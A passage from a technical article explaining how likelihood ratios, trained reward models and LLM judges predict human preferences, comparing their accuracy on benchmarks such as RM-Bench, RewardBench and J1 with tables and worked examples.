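Before tuning, B leads A by 15 in log-likelihood. With β = 0.1, A overtakes B only if more than 82% of people prefer A. If 62% do, perfect tuning narrows the lead to 10, as in the table, and B remains more likely. Raw likelihood would then mispredict the majority's choice, while the ratio would correctly predict both the choice and the size of the majority. Real tuning falls well short of perfect, so the formula only partly explains why tuned models' likelihoods agree poorly with human preferences. Chen and colleagues still consider raw likelihood more important for their purpose, because it determines what a model writes.

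### Tests of the correction

The cleanest comparison comes from *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024), which tests reward models on 1,327 prompts about general knowledge, maths, code and safety. For most prompts, GPT-4o wrote both a correct answer and one with an error. Each answer has a short, a detailed and a formatted version, and the test compares every version of the correct answer with every version of the wrong one. For a signal that responded only to length or formatting, losses on some comparisons would therefore cancel gains on others.

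Liu and colleagues took two models that other researchers had trained on each of four preference datasets, a conventional reward model and a model tuned with DPO. They scored the DPO model with and without its reference model. Scoring it without the reference model amounts to using total likelihood.

| Training data | DPO model's likelihood alone | Conventional reward model | DPO model with reference |
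|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 54.4% | 60.1% | 62.1% |
| StackExchange | 53.6% | 56.9% | 59.9% |
| Nectar | 44.6% | 54.1% | 58.8% |
| Chatbot Arena 2023 | 47.8% | 52.2% | 57.5% |

Likelihood alone averaged 50% accuracy, the same as guessing. Subtracting the reference model's likelihood added between 6 and 14 points, enough to beat the conventional reward model on every dataset. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) ran the same comparison on ten DPO models and also found clear drops in accuracy without the reference model.

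All of these scores are low in absolute terms, and RM-Bench's labels mark correct and safe answers rather than human votes. DPO models did much worse on human votes. Lambert and colleagues also scored models on four older datasets of human judgements, covering helpfulness, harmlessness, Reddit upvotes and summaries. The table compares one family of DPO models with a conventional reward model on these datasets and on RewardBench's own chat pairs, many of which match a strong model's answer with a weak one's.

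| Model | RewardBench chat pairs | Older human datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Tulu 2 DPO, 7 billion parameters | 97.5% | 47.7% |
| Tulu 2 DPO, 13 billion | 95.8% | 49.5% |
| Tulu 2 DPO, 70 billion | 97.5% | 52.8% |
| Starling-RM, 34 billion | 96.9% | 71.4% |

The other leading conventional reward models scored 72% to 75% on the human datasets. Some reward models have an advantage there because their developers trained them on data from the same sources, but Lambert and colleagues say this was not true of Starling. They consider the weak DPO results unexplained. The Tulu and Starling models differ in both training data and method, so the gap of about 20 points can't be attributed to DPO alone. A fair test would be to train DPO and conventional reward models on the same data, as in RM-Bench, and score them on human votes.

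The ratio can also be impractical to compute, because it requires token probabilities from both models, and developers who release a tuned model don't always release the one they started from.

### A reward from one model's next-token scores

A more ambitious proposal uses no preference data. In *Generalist Reward Models*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue that any model trained to predict the next token already contains a reward model, which they call the endogenous reward.

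Their argument uses inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the rewards that would explain an expert's behaviour. In this theory, each possible action has a Q-value, which is the reward for that action plus the expected future reward. The theory assumes that the expert chooses actions with probabilities proportional to exp(Q/α), where α controls how random the choices are. A language model similarly gives every possible next token a raw score, called a logit, and converts the logits to probabilities with the same exponential formula. Fitting Q-values to an expert's choices is therefore the same mathematical problem as training a language model on the expert's text, and Li and colleagues treat the logits as Q-values.

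To recover the reward for one token, they subtract the value of the position it leads to. Write s for the text so far, t for the next token and s′ for the text with t added. The value V(s) is α log Σ exp(Q/α), summed over all possible next tokens, and the reward is

r(s, t) = Q(s, t) − V(s′) = α log π(t | s) + V(s) − V(s′)

Adding up the rewards over a whole answer makes nearly all the V terms cancel, since each position's value appears once with a plus and once with a minus. Only the value of the prompt remains:

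total reward = α log π(answer | prompt) + V(prompt)

Both answers in a pair have the same prompt, so V(prompt) cancels as well. The endogenous reward therefore makes the same choice as total log-likelihood, which did worse than chance on human judgements in the tests by Chen and colleagues. The proof is valid, but as the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) points out, it assumes that the training text consists of near-optimal demonstrations by an expert. Ordinary web text is what people write, which is not always what they would prefer to read.

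Li and colleagues also prove a limit on how far the reward's predicted preferences can be from the true ones, but the limit grows with the length of the answer. With α = 1 and an error of up to 0.1 in each token's log-probability, the limit is too loose to exclude any difference between predicted and true preferences once an answer reaches 20 tokens.

The tested version differs from the one in the proof by giving early tokens more weight, on the grounds that they influence everything after them. For RM-Bench, each token counted 7% less than the one before, down to a minimum weight of 3%. In a 400-token answer, the first 49 tokens carry 57% of the total weight. This weighting reduces the penalty for length and also stops the V terms from cancelling, so the tested signal isn't plain likelihood.

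They applied it to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, and compared the results with those from trained reward models and from the same model prompted as a judge in three ways.

| Signal | Chat | Maths | Code | Safety | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endogenous reward | 84.7% | 56.7% | 53.2% | 91.2% | 70.2% |
| Skywork-Reward 8B (trained) | 69.5% | 60.6% | 54.5% | 95.7% | 70.1% |
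| Nemotron-340B-Reward (trained) | 71.2% | 59.8% | 59.4% | 87.5% | 69.5% |
| Judge: is this answer good? | 60.1% | 58.5% | 36.8% | 86.4% | 64.6% |
| Judge: is answer 2 better? | 55.1% | 50.8% | 50.6% | 80.4% | 61.4% |
| Judge: score from 1 to 10 | 42.7% | 29.8% | 15.5% | 75.5% | 44.2% |

The endogenous reward matched the best trained reward models overall only because of its large lead on chat. Both trained models beat it on maths and code. The endogenous reward's overall lead of 0.1 points over Skywork is negligible, and the published totals for the untrained methods differ slightly from the averages of their subject scores. For the endogenous reward, that average is 71.5%.

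The judges were weak baselines because each had to reply with a single word or number, without reasoning first. The judge that scored answers from 1 to 10 probably performed so poorly because it often gave both answers the same score, which counts as a failure. The result shows that a small model's token probabilities can contain more information than its one-word verdicts, but not how the method would compare with a current judge that reasons before deciding.

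In a second test, each prompt came with a description of what a particular user wanted. The endogenous reward was right 55% to 63% of the time across five groups of prompts, compared with 55% to 58% for the best judge. Instructions can also steer the endogenous reward, which is an advantage over a conventional reward model with one fixed standard. When Li and colleagues gave the model a prompt suited to academic readers, it picked the intended answer in 77% of academic pairs, compared with only 30% when they gave it an entertainment prompt.

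Later work has sometimes claimed more than the derivation supports. *LC-ERD* (2026), which repeats the proof as a basis for training models to reason, describes the recovered reward as capturing the logical consistency of the training data. The proof shows only that the reward explains which tokens appear in the data, so the reward can be as high for a common mistake as for a valid argument. Li and colleagues acknowledge that training a model on its own endogenous reward could reinforce false statements that fit its learned patterns. For example, if most of its training text describes Venus as the closest planet, the reward for that claim will be high.

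## How does a reward model predict preferences?

A reward model learns to score answers by training on pairs in which people have labeled the better one. These labels give it information that likelihood lacks, because ordinary text doesn't show which of two statements readers would prefer. Its predictions depend heavily on the quality of the labels, and the biggest recent improvement in open reward models came from cleaning the data, not from a new design.

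### From a language model to a score

As a language model reads a text, it computes a hidden state at each token, a long list of numbers that represents the text up to that point. Its output layer turns the hidden state into a score for every possible next token. To build a reward model, developers remove this layer and substitute one that outputs a single number:

r(x, y) = w · h + b

Here h is the hidden state at the last token of answer y to prompt x, w contains one weight for each number in h, and b is a constant. In Llama 3.2 1B, h contains 2,048 numbers, so the new layer adds 2,049 parameters to a model with about a billion.

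The new layer starts with random weights, so its scores are meaningless before training. *CRISP* (2026), a project on cultural norms, trained the new layer and the whole Qwen3 model beneath it. *OR Else* (2026) left the language model unchanged and trained only a small added network on 8,000 pairs. This takes much less compute, but the added network can use only the information already in the language model's hidden states.

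The last token matters because only its hidden state can reflect the whole answer. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) points out that the usual method discards the model's output at every other token. Miao, Liang and Du (2026), in *AdaJudge*, argue that this design catches a wrong conclusion but often misses an earlier flaw. Averaging the hidden states over all tokens instead dilutes a single error in a long answer. Their model combines several ways of summarising the hidden states, weighted according to the prompt. With Qwen3-8B and about 40,500 human-labelled pairs, it scored 71.1% on RM-Bench, the test of correct answers against subtly wrong ones, compared with 67.3% for both the last-token and averaging designs.

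### What one training pair does

Training uses the Bradley–Terry formula to turn the difference between two scores into a predicted chance of winning. For each pair, it tries to reduce this loss:

loss = −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's actual choice. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) shows that minimising the average loss is the same as finding the scores that make the recorded choices most probable.

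Suppose the model scores answer A at 1.2 and answer B at 0.2. The difference is 1, so the model predicts a 73% chance that a person will prefer A.

| Person's choice | Probability the model gave it | Loss | Push on each score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 73% | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| B | 27% | 1.31 | 0.73 |

Training raises the preferred answer's score and lowers the rejected answer's score by the same amount. That amount is proportional to the size of the loss's slope, which equals the probability the model gave to the rejected answer. If A scores 1.2 and B scores 0.2, the model predicts a 73% chance that a person will prefer A. If the person chose B and we move each score by a tenth of the slope, B rises to about 0.27, A falls to about 1.13, and the predicted chance for A drops to 70%.

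Training changes the model's weights instead of editing the scores directly, so training on one pair also shifts the scores of other answers. This lets the model generalize. If people keep choosing direct answers over vague ones, for example, the model learns to give direct answers higher scores on new questions too.

Updates are largest, with a size close to 1, when the model scores the rejected response far above the preferred one. Equal scores give an update of 0.5, so *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) isn't quite right when it describes updates as largest for similar scores. A wrong label therefore causes the largest update in the wrong direction on a pair that the model was confidently getting right.

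When many people vote on the same pair, the loss is lowest when the difference between the two scores matches the split in votes. If 70 of 100 people choose A, that happens when A scores 0.85 higher than B, which predicts a 70% chance for A. But most datasets have only one label per pair, so the loss keeps falling as the chosen response's score rises further above the other's. Training on the same pairs repeatedly can make the model's predictions for them far too confident, which is why, according to Lambert, developers usually train on the data only once.

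When an InstructGPT contractor ranked nine answers to a prompt, each answer appeared in eight of the resulting pairs. Scattering these pairs through the training data made the reward model overfit, so Ouyang and colleagues processed all the pairs from one prompt together and averaged their losses.

### Why a single score has no fixed meaning

The loss depends only on the difference between two scores, and training compares answers only within a prompt, so the scores for one prompt can all be higher than those for another. If an answer about eggs scores 1.2 and an answer about taxes scores 0.9, the egg answer isn't necessarily better. Scores from two versions of the same model aren't comparable either, as *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) notes. A score of zero has no special meaning, so a rule such as "discard every answer that scores below zero" needs separate testing.

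In principle, the size of the difference between two scores shows how likely the higher-scoring response is to be preferred. A lead of 1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1, or a 73% chance. Doubling every score would leave the model's choices unchanged but raise that 73% to 88%. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore recommends checking whether predicted chances match observed ones, as well as measuring accuracy on pairs kept out of training.

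### What a reward model can and cannot learn from votes

Suppose people regularly prefer answers that admit uncertainty to answers that guess. Both kinds of answer may be equally predictable as text, in which case perplexity can't separate them, but a reward model could learn the preference from a few thousand labelled pairs. It can also learn to score an unusual correct answer above a familiar wrong one, if voters noticed the error and the underlying language model can detect it.

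A reward model's accuracy depends partly on the language model it is built from. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3 models of four sizes on the same preference data. Accuracy on the factual questions in RewardBench 2, a harder successor to RewardBench, rose from 58.2% with 0.6 billion parameters to 79.8% with 8 billion. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) reports that reward models also keep some of the underlying model's value biases.

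Random mistakes by annotators affect a reward model differently from shared ones. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) cites agreement of only about 63% between annotators on Anthropic's HH data. If all pairs were equally hard, about one label in four would go against the majority view. Suppose 90% of people would prefer A on careful reading, but a quarter of labels flip at random. Then 70% of the labels still favour A, and with enough data the model still ranks A first, though less confidently. More data doesn't fix a mistake that annotators share. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of annotators who reward confidence even when the answer is wrong. A reward model trained on their labels will learn to score confident answers higher.

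A standard reward model also mispredicts votes when voters have different tastes. If 60% of voters always prefer short answers and 40% always prefer long ones, the model scores short answers about 0.4 higher and mispredicts every vote from the second group, even though those voters are consistent. Earlier work cited by Wang and colleagues shows that when the data doesn't record these differences, Bradley–Terry training in effect applies the Borda count, a voting rule that ranks each option by how often it beats the others. This rule ignores how strongly people feel, so an answer that 60% of voters slightly prefer beats one that the other 40% badly need.

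Wang and colleagues' model produces many possible scores for an answer instead of one. The spread of these scores shows where people are likely to disagree, but someone who needs a single choice still has to combine them. On *RMGAP* (2026), which tests reward models on a range of preferences, the best conventional model picked the right answer in 70.0% of pairs. Qwen3-235B, a far larger general model, reached 69.8% when prompted to score the answers, so size alone doesn't seem enough to predict varied preferences well.

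A reward model can also fail on kinds of answer that were rare in its training data. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) tested the 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2 model on 291 comparisons between an answer that used stored facts about the user and one that didn't. People preferred the personalised answer 45.0% of the time, but the model picked it 81.1% of the time. The model agreed with people in 52.9% of comparisons, less than the 55.0% from always picking the answer without personal facts. With the stored facts removed from its input, it picked the personalised answer only 19.6% of the time. The model had apparently learned to reward answers for using information in the prompt, whether or not people would prefer them.

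### How the training data has changed

Early developers of reward models mostly paid people to label new pairs. Later ones combined public datasets, including many in which a language model had written the answers, chosen the winner or both. Skywork's developers trained their first reward models, released in 2024, on only 80,000 pairs, while InternLM2's developers used 2.4 million. Neither larger datasets nor new loss functions steadily improved reward models. By mid-2025, Liu and colleagues had found that 16 of the top 20 models on RewardBench shared a base model or had very similar training data, and that gains on RewardBench often did not carry over to other benchmarks.

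For Skywork-Reward-V2, Liu and colleagues collected 40 million existing preference pairs from more than 40 public sources and worked in two stages to correct them.

In the first stage, people checked a small set of pairs. They could use search engines and language models, and had to search when a label depended on a fact, but they made the final decision. Several language models then labelled more pairs, with up to eight similar human-checked examples in each prompt. The researchers trained a reward model on the machine labels and tested it on the human ones. Where it made mistakes or had low confidence, they searched the pool for similar pairs and labelled those next. Eight rounds produced about a million pairs.

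The second stage filtered the remaining tens of millions of pairs without further human work. The researchers trained another reward model on only the human-checked pairs. They kept a pair if its original label agreed with this model and with either the best first-stage reward model or the language models' judgment. This left about 26 million pairs.

The finished 8-billion-parameter model used the standard loss and single-number output. It averaged 85.8% on seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8% for the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters. Only one of the seven benchmarks consists of votes from Chatbot Arena, and several others mainly test correctness, so the average doesn't measure agreement with ordinary users.

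Several experiments suggest that data quality mattered more than quantity. On an early version of the dataset, adding 12 million uncurated pairs gave no improvement over the small starting set alone. Training on about 290,000 curated pairs was enough to beat the earlier 70-billion-parameter model. One round of curation by language models alone added only 0.1 points.

Human checking helped much more, but only when the annotators had good information:

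| Training data | Average score |
|---|---|
| Starting set | 71.0 |
| Plus pairs that people judged from the conversation alone | 71.4 |
| Plus pairs judged with a description of what a good answer needs | 72.1 |
| Plus pairs judged with those descriptions, search and other tools | 74.2 |

The three groups of added pairs were different samples, and models trained on them before this experiment differed by up to 0.6 points. The 0.4-point gain from unaided judgement could therefore be noise, but the 3.2-point gain from the full procedure is much less likely to be.

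A comparison with Miao and colleagues' results also suggests that data matters more than design. Their combined summary raised Qwen3-8B's RM-Bench score by 3.8 points over the last-token design. The Skywork model built on Qwen3-8B was trained on a far larger curated dataset and scored 82.6%, about 15 points above their last-token version. The two teams used different training methods, so not all of this gap comes from the data.

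These improvements also changed what the labels represent. Annotators followed written criteria for each pair instead of voting for the answer they liked, gave priority to objective questions and discarded pairs they couldn't judge. The resulting model probably predicts a careful fact-checker's judgment better than a casual reader's vote. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure may miss minority preferences. Over 99% of the full dataset contains prompts or answers written by language models, and over 95% is in English.

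Curated datasets can also be much smaller. Nvidia's *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) used 82,000 pairs, many of them labelled by people. The researchers added pairs in which a stronger language model deliberately wrote a bad answer and a weaker one wrote a good answer. These pairs make it harder for the reward model to succeed by recognising which model wrote each answer.

### Open reward models in 2026

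In a June 2026 comparison, *Skill-RM* (2026) still listed the 8-billion-parameter version of Skywork-Reward-V2 as the best model with a single-number output, averaging 85.6% on three benchmarks. The paper's own method reached 86.2%, but it uses a general language model with 27 billion parameters as a judge. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) also reports a higher score than Skywork's on RewardBench 2. Its method combines a language model's scores on a list of criteria, an overall score and programs that check explicit requirements, such as a word limit.

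Other researchers have changed what the model learns from each answer. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to predict both people's choices and their ratings of separate qualities. A 7-billion-parameter version beat a 70-billion-parameter baseline. *RLBFF* (2025) turns written human feedback into yes-or-no questions, such as whether the information is accurate, and trains the model to answer them. It outperformed Bradley–Terry training on the same amount of data. Users can also choose which question to score an answer on, instead of judging every answer by a single general standard.

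### The cost of a score

A trained reward model scores each answer in one pass through the network, processing all the answer's tokens in parallel and generating no text. An LLM judge that generates 300 tokens of reasoning needs about 300 further passes, which must run one after another because each new token depends on the previous ones. Because the reward model scores answers separately, 16 candidates need only 16 scores, while comparing every pair would take 120 judgements. Separate scoring also means that the order of the answers cannot affect the result.

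Skipping written reasoning saves computation but can lower accuracy. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) tested a 4-billion-parameter model that can score answers with or without written reasoning. It averaged 81.4% on three benchmarks with reasoning and 76.9% without. But the Skywork model built on the same Qwen3 model also averaged 81.4% without written reasoning, so better training data may sometimes achieve the same gain without extra computation for every answer.

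## How does an LLM judge predict preferences?

An LLM judge needs no preference data of its own, because its standard for a good answer comes from its general training and the instructions in its prompt. This makes it quick to set up, but its standard may differ from the voters'. A generative reward model is trained further on pairs with a known winner, which makes its verdicts more accurate and less dependent on the order of the answers. Writing out a judgement takes much longer than computing a single score, and often adds little accuracy on everyday chat.

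### One judgement, step by step

To have an LLM judge compare the two answers about boiling an egg, where A recommends six minutes and B explains that times vary, a program puts the question and both answers into a prompt with instructions. *J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a typical prompt, which tells the model to act as an impartial judge, set out what a good answer needs, compare the two answers and, where useful, draft its own. It also tells the model to ignore the order of the answers, their length and the assistants' names. The verdict must come last and in a fixed format so that a program can find it.

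The judge might write that the user wanted a time, that A gives one and that B avoids the question, and then choose A. The program then swaps the answers and runs the judge again. If the judge chooses the six-minute answer both times, that answer wins. If it chooses the first answer shown both times, the verdicts conflict.

Many evaluators record a tie when the judge's verdicts for the two response orders conflict. Chiang and colleagues instead averaged the two verdicts when they used GPT-4-Turbo to compare models with GPT-3.5-Turbo on 350 prompts. A win scored 10, a tie 5 and a loss 0, and a significant win or loss counted three times. A significant win in one order and a narrow loss in the other therefore averaged 7.5, while a narrow win and a narrow loss averaged 5, the same as a tie.

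A stricter measure counts a judge as correct only if it picks the right answer in both orders. An 8-billion-parameter version of J1 did this on 43.9% of pairs that matched a correct answer with an incorrect one. It was wrong in both orders on about 27% and changed its verdict on 28.7%. Counting each change as half right gives 58.3%, which is also its average accuracy in a single order. Swapping identifies the pairs on which the verdict depended on the order, but it doesn't make the judge more accurate overall. On pairs where the verdict stayed the same, the judge was right 62% of the time.

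### Scores and rubrics

A judge can also grade one answer at a time, and the answer with the higher grade wins. Zheng and colleagues asked for a rating from 1 to 10, and one of their prompts included a reference answer. Grading answers separately removes the effect of order, as it does with a reward model, but two answers often get the same grade. When Whitehouse and colleagues asked an untrained Llama 3.1 8B for scores from 0 to 10, with one decimal place allowed, it gave both answers the same score on 25.1% of the correct-or-incorrect pairs. Training reduced the share of ties to 9.4%.

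Whitehouse and colleagues found that the trained grader beat the trained pairwise judge, by 53.8% to 43.9%, on a strict measure that counts every tie and every changed verdict as an error. Counting ties and changed verdicts as half right gives the grader 58.5% and the judge 58.3%, so the two methods were about equally good at telling the answers apart. Averaging 32 grades per answer helped the 70-billion-parameter grader more, raising its score from 65.0% to 74.8%. Breaking its ties at random would have gained about 7 of those 10 points.

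In rubric-based grading, the judge checks the answers against a list of criteria before choosing between them. *Judging in Latent Space* (Yuan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with an arithmetic question whose correct answer is −4. The five criteria are that the answer addresses the question, calculates correctly, shows its steps, states a final result and uses standard notation. The judge prefers an answer that meets all five to one that gives 0 without any working and meets three.

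Counting criteria doesn't always settle the choice. In another example from the same training data, both answers gave the number 7 and met every criterion, but the written evaluation favoured the one that used a full sentence, which the rubric didn't require.

### Whose standards does a judge apply?

A reward model learns from votes what voters like, whereas a judge starts with a general sense of quality. Developers tune most chat models on preference data, so human choices have usually influenced that sense too, but those choices may come from different people and serve a different purpose. If the judge's prompt favors answers that mention everything that affects cooking time, the judge could reasonably pick the vaguer egg answer. If voters like long answers, a judge that follows an instruction to ignore length will predict their votes less well.

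Yuan and colleagues measured how much the criteria affect one judge's choices by changing a single criterion in the rubrics for 398 pairs. In one pair, both answers said who created Superman, one in a sentence and the other in a paragraph with some publishing history. The original criterion rewarded concision, and the edited one rewarded enriching detail. Edits like this raised the log-odds of the judge choosing the newly favoured answer by 4.58 on average, enough to raise a 50% chance to 99%. Rewording a criterion without changing its meaning had a much smaller effect.

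A developer can therefore change a judge's criteria by editing a sentence, without collecting new votes. But somebody has to know what the voters want, and running the same judge more times won't help if the rubric describes something else. One remedy is to use existing votes to choose the rubric. OpenRubrics, the dataset that Yuan and colleagues used, includes a machine-written rubric only if judging by it leads to the answer labelled as preferred.

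### Reading a preference from the verdict's probabilities

Like any other token, a judge's verdict comes with a probability. Suppose A gets 0.54, B gets 0.36 and all other tokens share the remaining 0.10. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) gives a formula for yes-or-no verdicts that works equally well for A and B:

P(A) = q(A) / (q(A) + q(B))

Here q(A) is the total probability of the tokens that express a verdict for A, such as the letter with and without a space before it. The result is P(A) = 0.6, a mild preference for A. Taking the most likely token would record a win for A, the same as if P(A) were 0.99.

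Probabilities can resolve a conflict between the two orders. If the six-minute answer has a probability of 0.9 when it comes first and 0.4 when it comes second, the two verdicts disagree, but the average is 0.65, so the six-minute answer is still preferred.

Grades benefit in the same way. Suppose a judge gives these probabilities to each grade:

| Answer | 5 | 7 | 8 | 9 | Likeliest grade | Mean grade |
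|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 7 | 7.9 |
| Y | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 6.2 |

Both answers have the same most likely grade (the mode), but X has a clearly higher mean. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) found in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* that the mean beat the mode in every setting they tested, whether the judge graded single answers, compared pairs or ranked lists. Risk-averse rules, which penalise an answer for a real chance of a low grade, often did better than the mean. When the judge sees a pair in only one order and has only two possible verdicts, the mean and the mode always pick the same answer, so the mean's advantage must come from finer scales or from combining several judgements.

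They also found that written reasoning can narrow the spread of the probabilities and often makes the judge's predictions worse. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) suggests that this happens because the verdict is already settled in the reasoning text, and the verdict token merely copies it. The probabilities then reflect how sure the model is of its own conclusion rather than how close the two answers were.

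*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) shows that these probabilities can be misleading. Across 490 pairs, most of the token probabilities for A were above 0.8 or below 0.2. In the group where they averaged 3%, A won 31% of the time. Asking the judge to write down a probability reduced the average error from 0.27 to 0.12, but the written probabilities were not always reliable. In the group where the written probabilities averaged 69%, A won only 46% of the time.

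Another option is to run the whole judgement several times and look at how the votes split. A majority vote treats 3–2 and 5–0 alike, so *Distribution-Calibrated Inference Time Compute for Thinking LLM-as-a-Judge* proposes using the full vote counts, including ties.

A method that takes less compute reads the probabilities for the first token, before the judge generates any text. AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark that ranks chat models, calculates its main win rate from a single token's probabilities. But judges don't always start with a verdict, even when instructed to. In *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) prompted five small judges to answer with exactly one character. On one set of technical questions, Qwen3-8B would have started with a verdict in both orders on only 51% of pairs. Changing the labels from X and Y to 1 and 2 raised this to 68%.

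When a judge would have started its reply with something other than a verdict, a program that reads only the two verdict tokens still gets an answer, but that answer mostly reflects position. Villuri and colleagues examined 924 such pairs. The forced verdict changed with the order of the answers on 90% of them, nearly always in favour of the answer shown first. When the judge could write before deciding, the verdict changed on 48%. Accuracy differed by less than a point between the two methods in seven of ten tests, because the judges did little better than guess on these pairs either way. Reading only the verdict tokens is therefore a reasonable shortcut for choosing an answer, but it greatly exaggerates how much the judge depends on order.

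### Does written reasoning help?

*Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) seems to contradict the finding that reasoning often hurts. It tests small Qwen3 models with built-in reasoning on and off, and tries several aids for the version without reasoning. The table shows the 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy on RewardBench, with every pair judged in both orders. The last column gives the computation relative to the plain judge.

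| Judge | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning off | 95.1% | 60.1% | 84.2% | 77.1% | 1.0× |
| Off, with seven solved examples | 94.3% | 69.4% | 91.7% | 79.2% | 8.2× |
| Off, with a reference answer | 95.1% | 70.3% | 90.0% | 85.7% | 1.4× |
| Off, with a rubric | 93.2% | 68.9% | 95.3% | 78.5% | 1.3× |
| Reasoning on | 96.1% | 78.8% | 87.7% | 96.1% | 1.8× |

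Reasoning helped most on maths, code and the hard chat pairs, where the judge has to check something. It added only one point on ordinary chat. A rubric worked better than reasoning on safety, probably because those labels follow a policy that a rubric can state. Qwen3's developers had also trained it to reason, whereas Wang, Zhang and Choi studied prompted reasoning, which may explain part of the difference.

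The judge's strength also matters. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) compared judges with and without a written explanation. Most were less consistent without one, but on hard pairs a few of the strongest models were equally or slightly more consistent.

### Training a judge by reinforcement learning

J1 is a generative reward model from Meta. Whitehouse and colleagues trained it by reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. This training requires pairs with a known winner, and they built 22,000 of them without human votes.

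- For 17,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, a language model first wrote an altered version of the prompt and then answered that version. The result reads well but responds to a slightly different request, so it serves as the worse answer to the original prompt.
- For 5,000 maths problems, the worse answer is one that reaches the wrong result.

During training, the judge writes five separate judgements for each pair. A judgement gets a reward of 1 if its verdict is correct and 0 if not, and training compares each reward with the group's average. If three of the five are correct, the average is 0.6, so the correct judgements become more likely and the other two less likely. If all five are correct, every reward equals the average and the pair provides no training signal. The reward depends only on the verdict, so it doesn't specify how the judge should reason.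 The judge learned to list criteria, write its own reference answer and recheck the candidates, usually in about 500 tokens.

To reduce position bias, the researchers put both orders of a pair into the same training batch. In one version of the reward, the judge receives it only if it is correct in both orders. The table shows results for the 8-billion-parameter model on pairs with one correct answer.

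| Training | Correct in one order | Correct in both orders | Verdict changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (Llama 3.1 8B) | 54.7% | 30.2% | 44.1% |
| One random order per pair | 58.3% | 38.3% | 36.7% |
| Both orders, rewarded separately | 59.2% | 39.1% | 36.8% |
| Both orders, rewarded only together | 58.4% | 43.9% | 28.7% |

Showing the model both orders of the responses had almost no effect unless the reward depended on consistency. Rewarding consistency cut the share of verdicts that changed with the order by about a fifth and lowered single-order accuracy by less than a percentage point.

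J1 can also learn from the same pairs to grade answers one at a time. The model scores the two answers separately and receives the reward if the better one gets the higher score, so no one has to define what each score means.

A judge trained on the synthetic pairs learns to detect answers that miss the request or reach a wrong result. The pairs contain no information about which of two sound answers people would prefer, and training the larger J1 model improved its agreement with human votes far less than its accuracy on questions with a right answer.

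### Can the written reasons be trusted?

Rewarding a judge only for its final verdict also leaves its reasons unchecked. The judge could pick the longer answer and then write criteria that favour it. In *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared a judge's verdict on each criterion with a reference drawn from human feedback. Training on final verdicts alone raised final-verdict accuracy from 72.8% to 74.9% but lowered accuracy on individual criteria from 58.6% to 54.3%.

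To address this, they add a second model that judges one criterion at a time without seeing the judge's final choice. The judge earns an extra reward when its verdict on a criterion matches the second model's. Together with guidance from high-quality rubrics during training, this raised accuracy to 76.7% on final verdicts and 65.8% on criteria. About a third of the judge's verdicts on individual criteria still differed from the reference, so its written reasons are a weak guide to why an answer won. The references also contain some error, because a language model produced them from human feedback.

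### Compressing the judgement

A judge might not need to write its text in words if the text matters mainly because it helps the judge reach a verdict. Yuan and colleagues built LatentGRM, which replaces each stretch of about eight tokens with one vector, a list of numbers that the model can take as input in place of a token. Each vector is a weighted mixture of the vectors for the ten most likely tokens.

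Training has two stages. First, one network compresses the opening part of a written evaluation into vectors, and a second network learns to reconstruct the rest of the evaluation and the verdict from them. This forces the vectors to keep the information needed for the verdict. In the second stage, the judge learns to produce the whole sequence of vectors itself and then output a verdict, without writing an evaluation. Splitting the text at the ends of sentences and criteria scored an average of 1.8 points higher on four tests than splitting it every eight tokens.

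The comparison judge had the same 8-billion-parameter base model, training data and rubrics as LatentGRM, but wrote its evaluations out in full. With a majority vote over five judgements, LatentGRM averaged 69.0% on eight tests and the comparison judge averaged 68.1%. The lead came from one test, which measured whether answers stay on topic, and the averages on the other seven were practically equal. LatentGRM used 64 to 79 steps per evaluation instead of 582 to 721 tokens, which made judging 6.1 to 7.0 times faster.

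The result is less impressive when compared with that of a third judge, which was trained on the same data to give only a verdict. The averages below cover the four tests on which Yuan and colleagues compared all three judges.

| Judge | One judgement | Five votes |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 69.8% | 71.8% |
| Written evaluation | 67.4% | 72.1% |
| LatentGRM | 70.4% | 73.5% |

With a single judgement, the verdict-only judge beat the one that wrote full evaluations. With five votes, it scored 67.4% on the hard chat pairs, below written evaluations (70.5%) and LatentGRM (73.0%). It also scored lower on precise instructions, with 41.6% compared with 45.0% for written evaluations and 43.4% for LatentGRM. On the other two tests, written evaluations did about as well as bare verdicts or worse, so LatentGRM, the compressed version, had little extra accuracy to preserve.

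A separate program can turn LatentGRM's vectors back into text. When the vectors came from compressing an existing written evaluation, the program recovered nearly all of the evaluation's verdicts on individual criteria. That doesn't show that it can faithfully turn vectors into text when the judge generates them without a written evaluation.

### The cost compared with a single score

The table shows how much each method generates to compare one pair, once, in one order.

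| Method | Generated per comparison |
|---|---|
| Reward model with a single score | Nothing |
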